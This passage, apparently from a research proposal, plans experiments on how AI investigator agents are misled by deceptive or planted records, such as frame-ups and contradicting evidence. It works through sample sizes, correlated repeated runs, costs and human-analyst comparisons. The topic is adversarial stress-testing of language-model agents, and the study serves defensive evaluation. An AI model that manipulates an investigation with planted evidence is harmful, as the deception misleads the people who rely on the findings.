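M-type deception does more harm in the first row and A-type in the other two, although the investigators behaved identically in all three. If delay costs nothing, the ranking changes when the cost of no answer passes 5. A single combined score would hide the reason for the ranking, so the experimenters should publish the separate outcomes and let each company apply its own costs.

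### How many cases?

Suppose the true rates of wrong conclusions are 30% after A-type deception and 45% after M-type. An experimenter might want an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power), and accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference if none exists. The standard approximation for the number of cases in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.45 − 0.30)² ≈ 160

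The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 100 cases per condition, the chance of detecting the difference falls to about 60%, and with 51, the number of scenarios Anand and colleagues used, to about 35%. Detecting a smaller difference, 30% versus 40%, would require about 350 cases per condition.

This formula assumes different cases in each condition. If every case appears in both versions, the experimenter can compare the results case by case and may need fewer cases. For example, if 20% of cases go wrong only in the M-type version and 5% only in the A-type version, about 85 cases are enough. Nobody knows these percentages in advance, so 160 is a sensible number to plan for.

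Comparing case by case also shows changes that don't appear in an average. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the same simulated intrusions with different sets of logs. Without the network logs, the share of attack actions that the agents' reports properly supported fell by only 1.6 percentage points. But the reports no longer supported 35.5% of the actions they had supported before, even though the remaining logs still contained enough evidence. Newly supported actions offset most of this loss.

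Running one case 160 times would show how consistently the agent behaves on that case. But a frame-up may work because of some peculiarity of the case, so the repeated runs would not be equivalent to 160 different cases. Zou and Xu (2026), in *WORTH Benchmark*, had eight models read the same mystery story up to five times each. In 31 of the 37 usable runs, the models picked exactly the same set of wrong people, so those errors are mostly evidence about that one story.

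A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per case and r is the correlation between results on the same case. With 16 cases, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.6, the 160 runs are equivalent to only 25 independent cases. Testing more models doesn't make up for having few cases either. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran 23 models on ten hacked computers, but their test still included only ten intrusions.

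Small variations on a case don't count as new cases. Wang, Li and colleagues produced 370 cases from 56 reconstructed attacks, and they grouped cases by original incident when estimating uncertainty. A set of 160 payroll thefts that differ only in the names would be much less informative than 160 intrusions with different methods, victims and evidence.

Testing four versions of each case, with and without the contradicting record, under three search rules makes 24 conditions. With 160 cases in each, that is 3,840 investigations per model. If each cost as much as Lu and colleagues' fault investigations, the total would be about $800 for Qwen3.5-Plus or $18,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Writing and checking 160 good cases would probably cost more.

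### Adding human investigators

Human analysts could work on the same cases with the same search tools, to show whether any difference is specific to language models. They would remember a case they had already seen, so each analyst should get only one version of it, with the versions rotated among analysts. Two versions of 160 cases make 320 investigations. If each took half an hour, 20 analysts could finish them in eight hours, though a full root cause analysis would take far longer. Results from the same analyst are correlated, so testing a few analysts on many cases would reveal little about analysts in general.

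People and models need the same instructions about guessing. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) compares them on detective cases, but its prompt tells the models to make their best guess when uncertain. That instruction would hide one of the main effects of A-type deception. Both groups should also get the same warning that some records may be false, or neither should get one.
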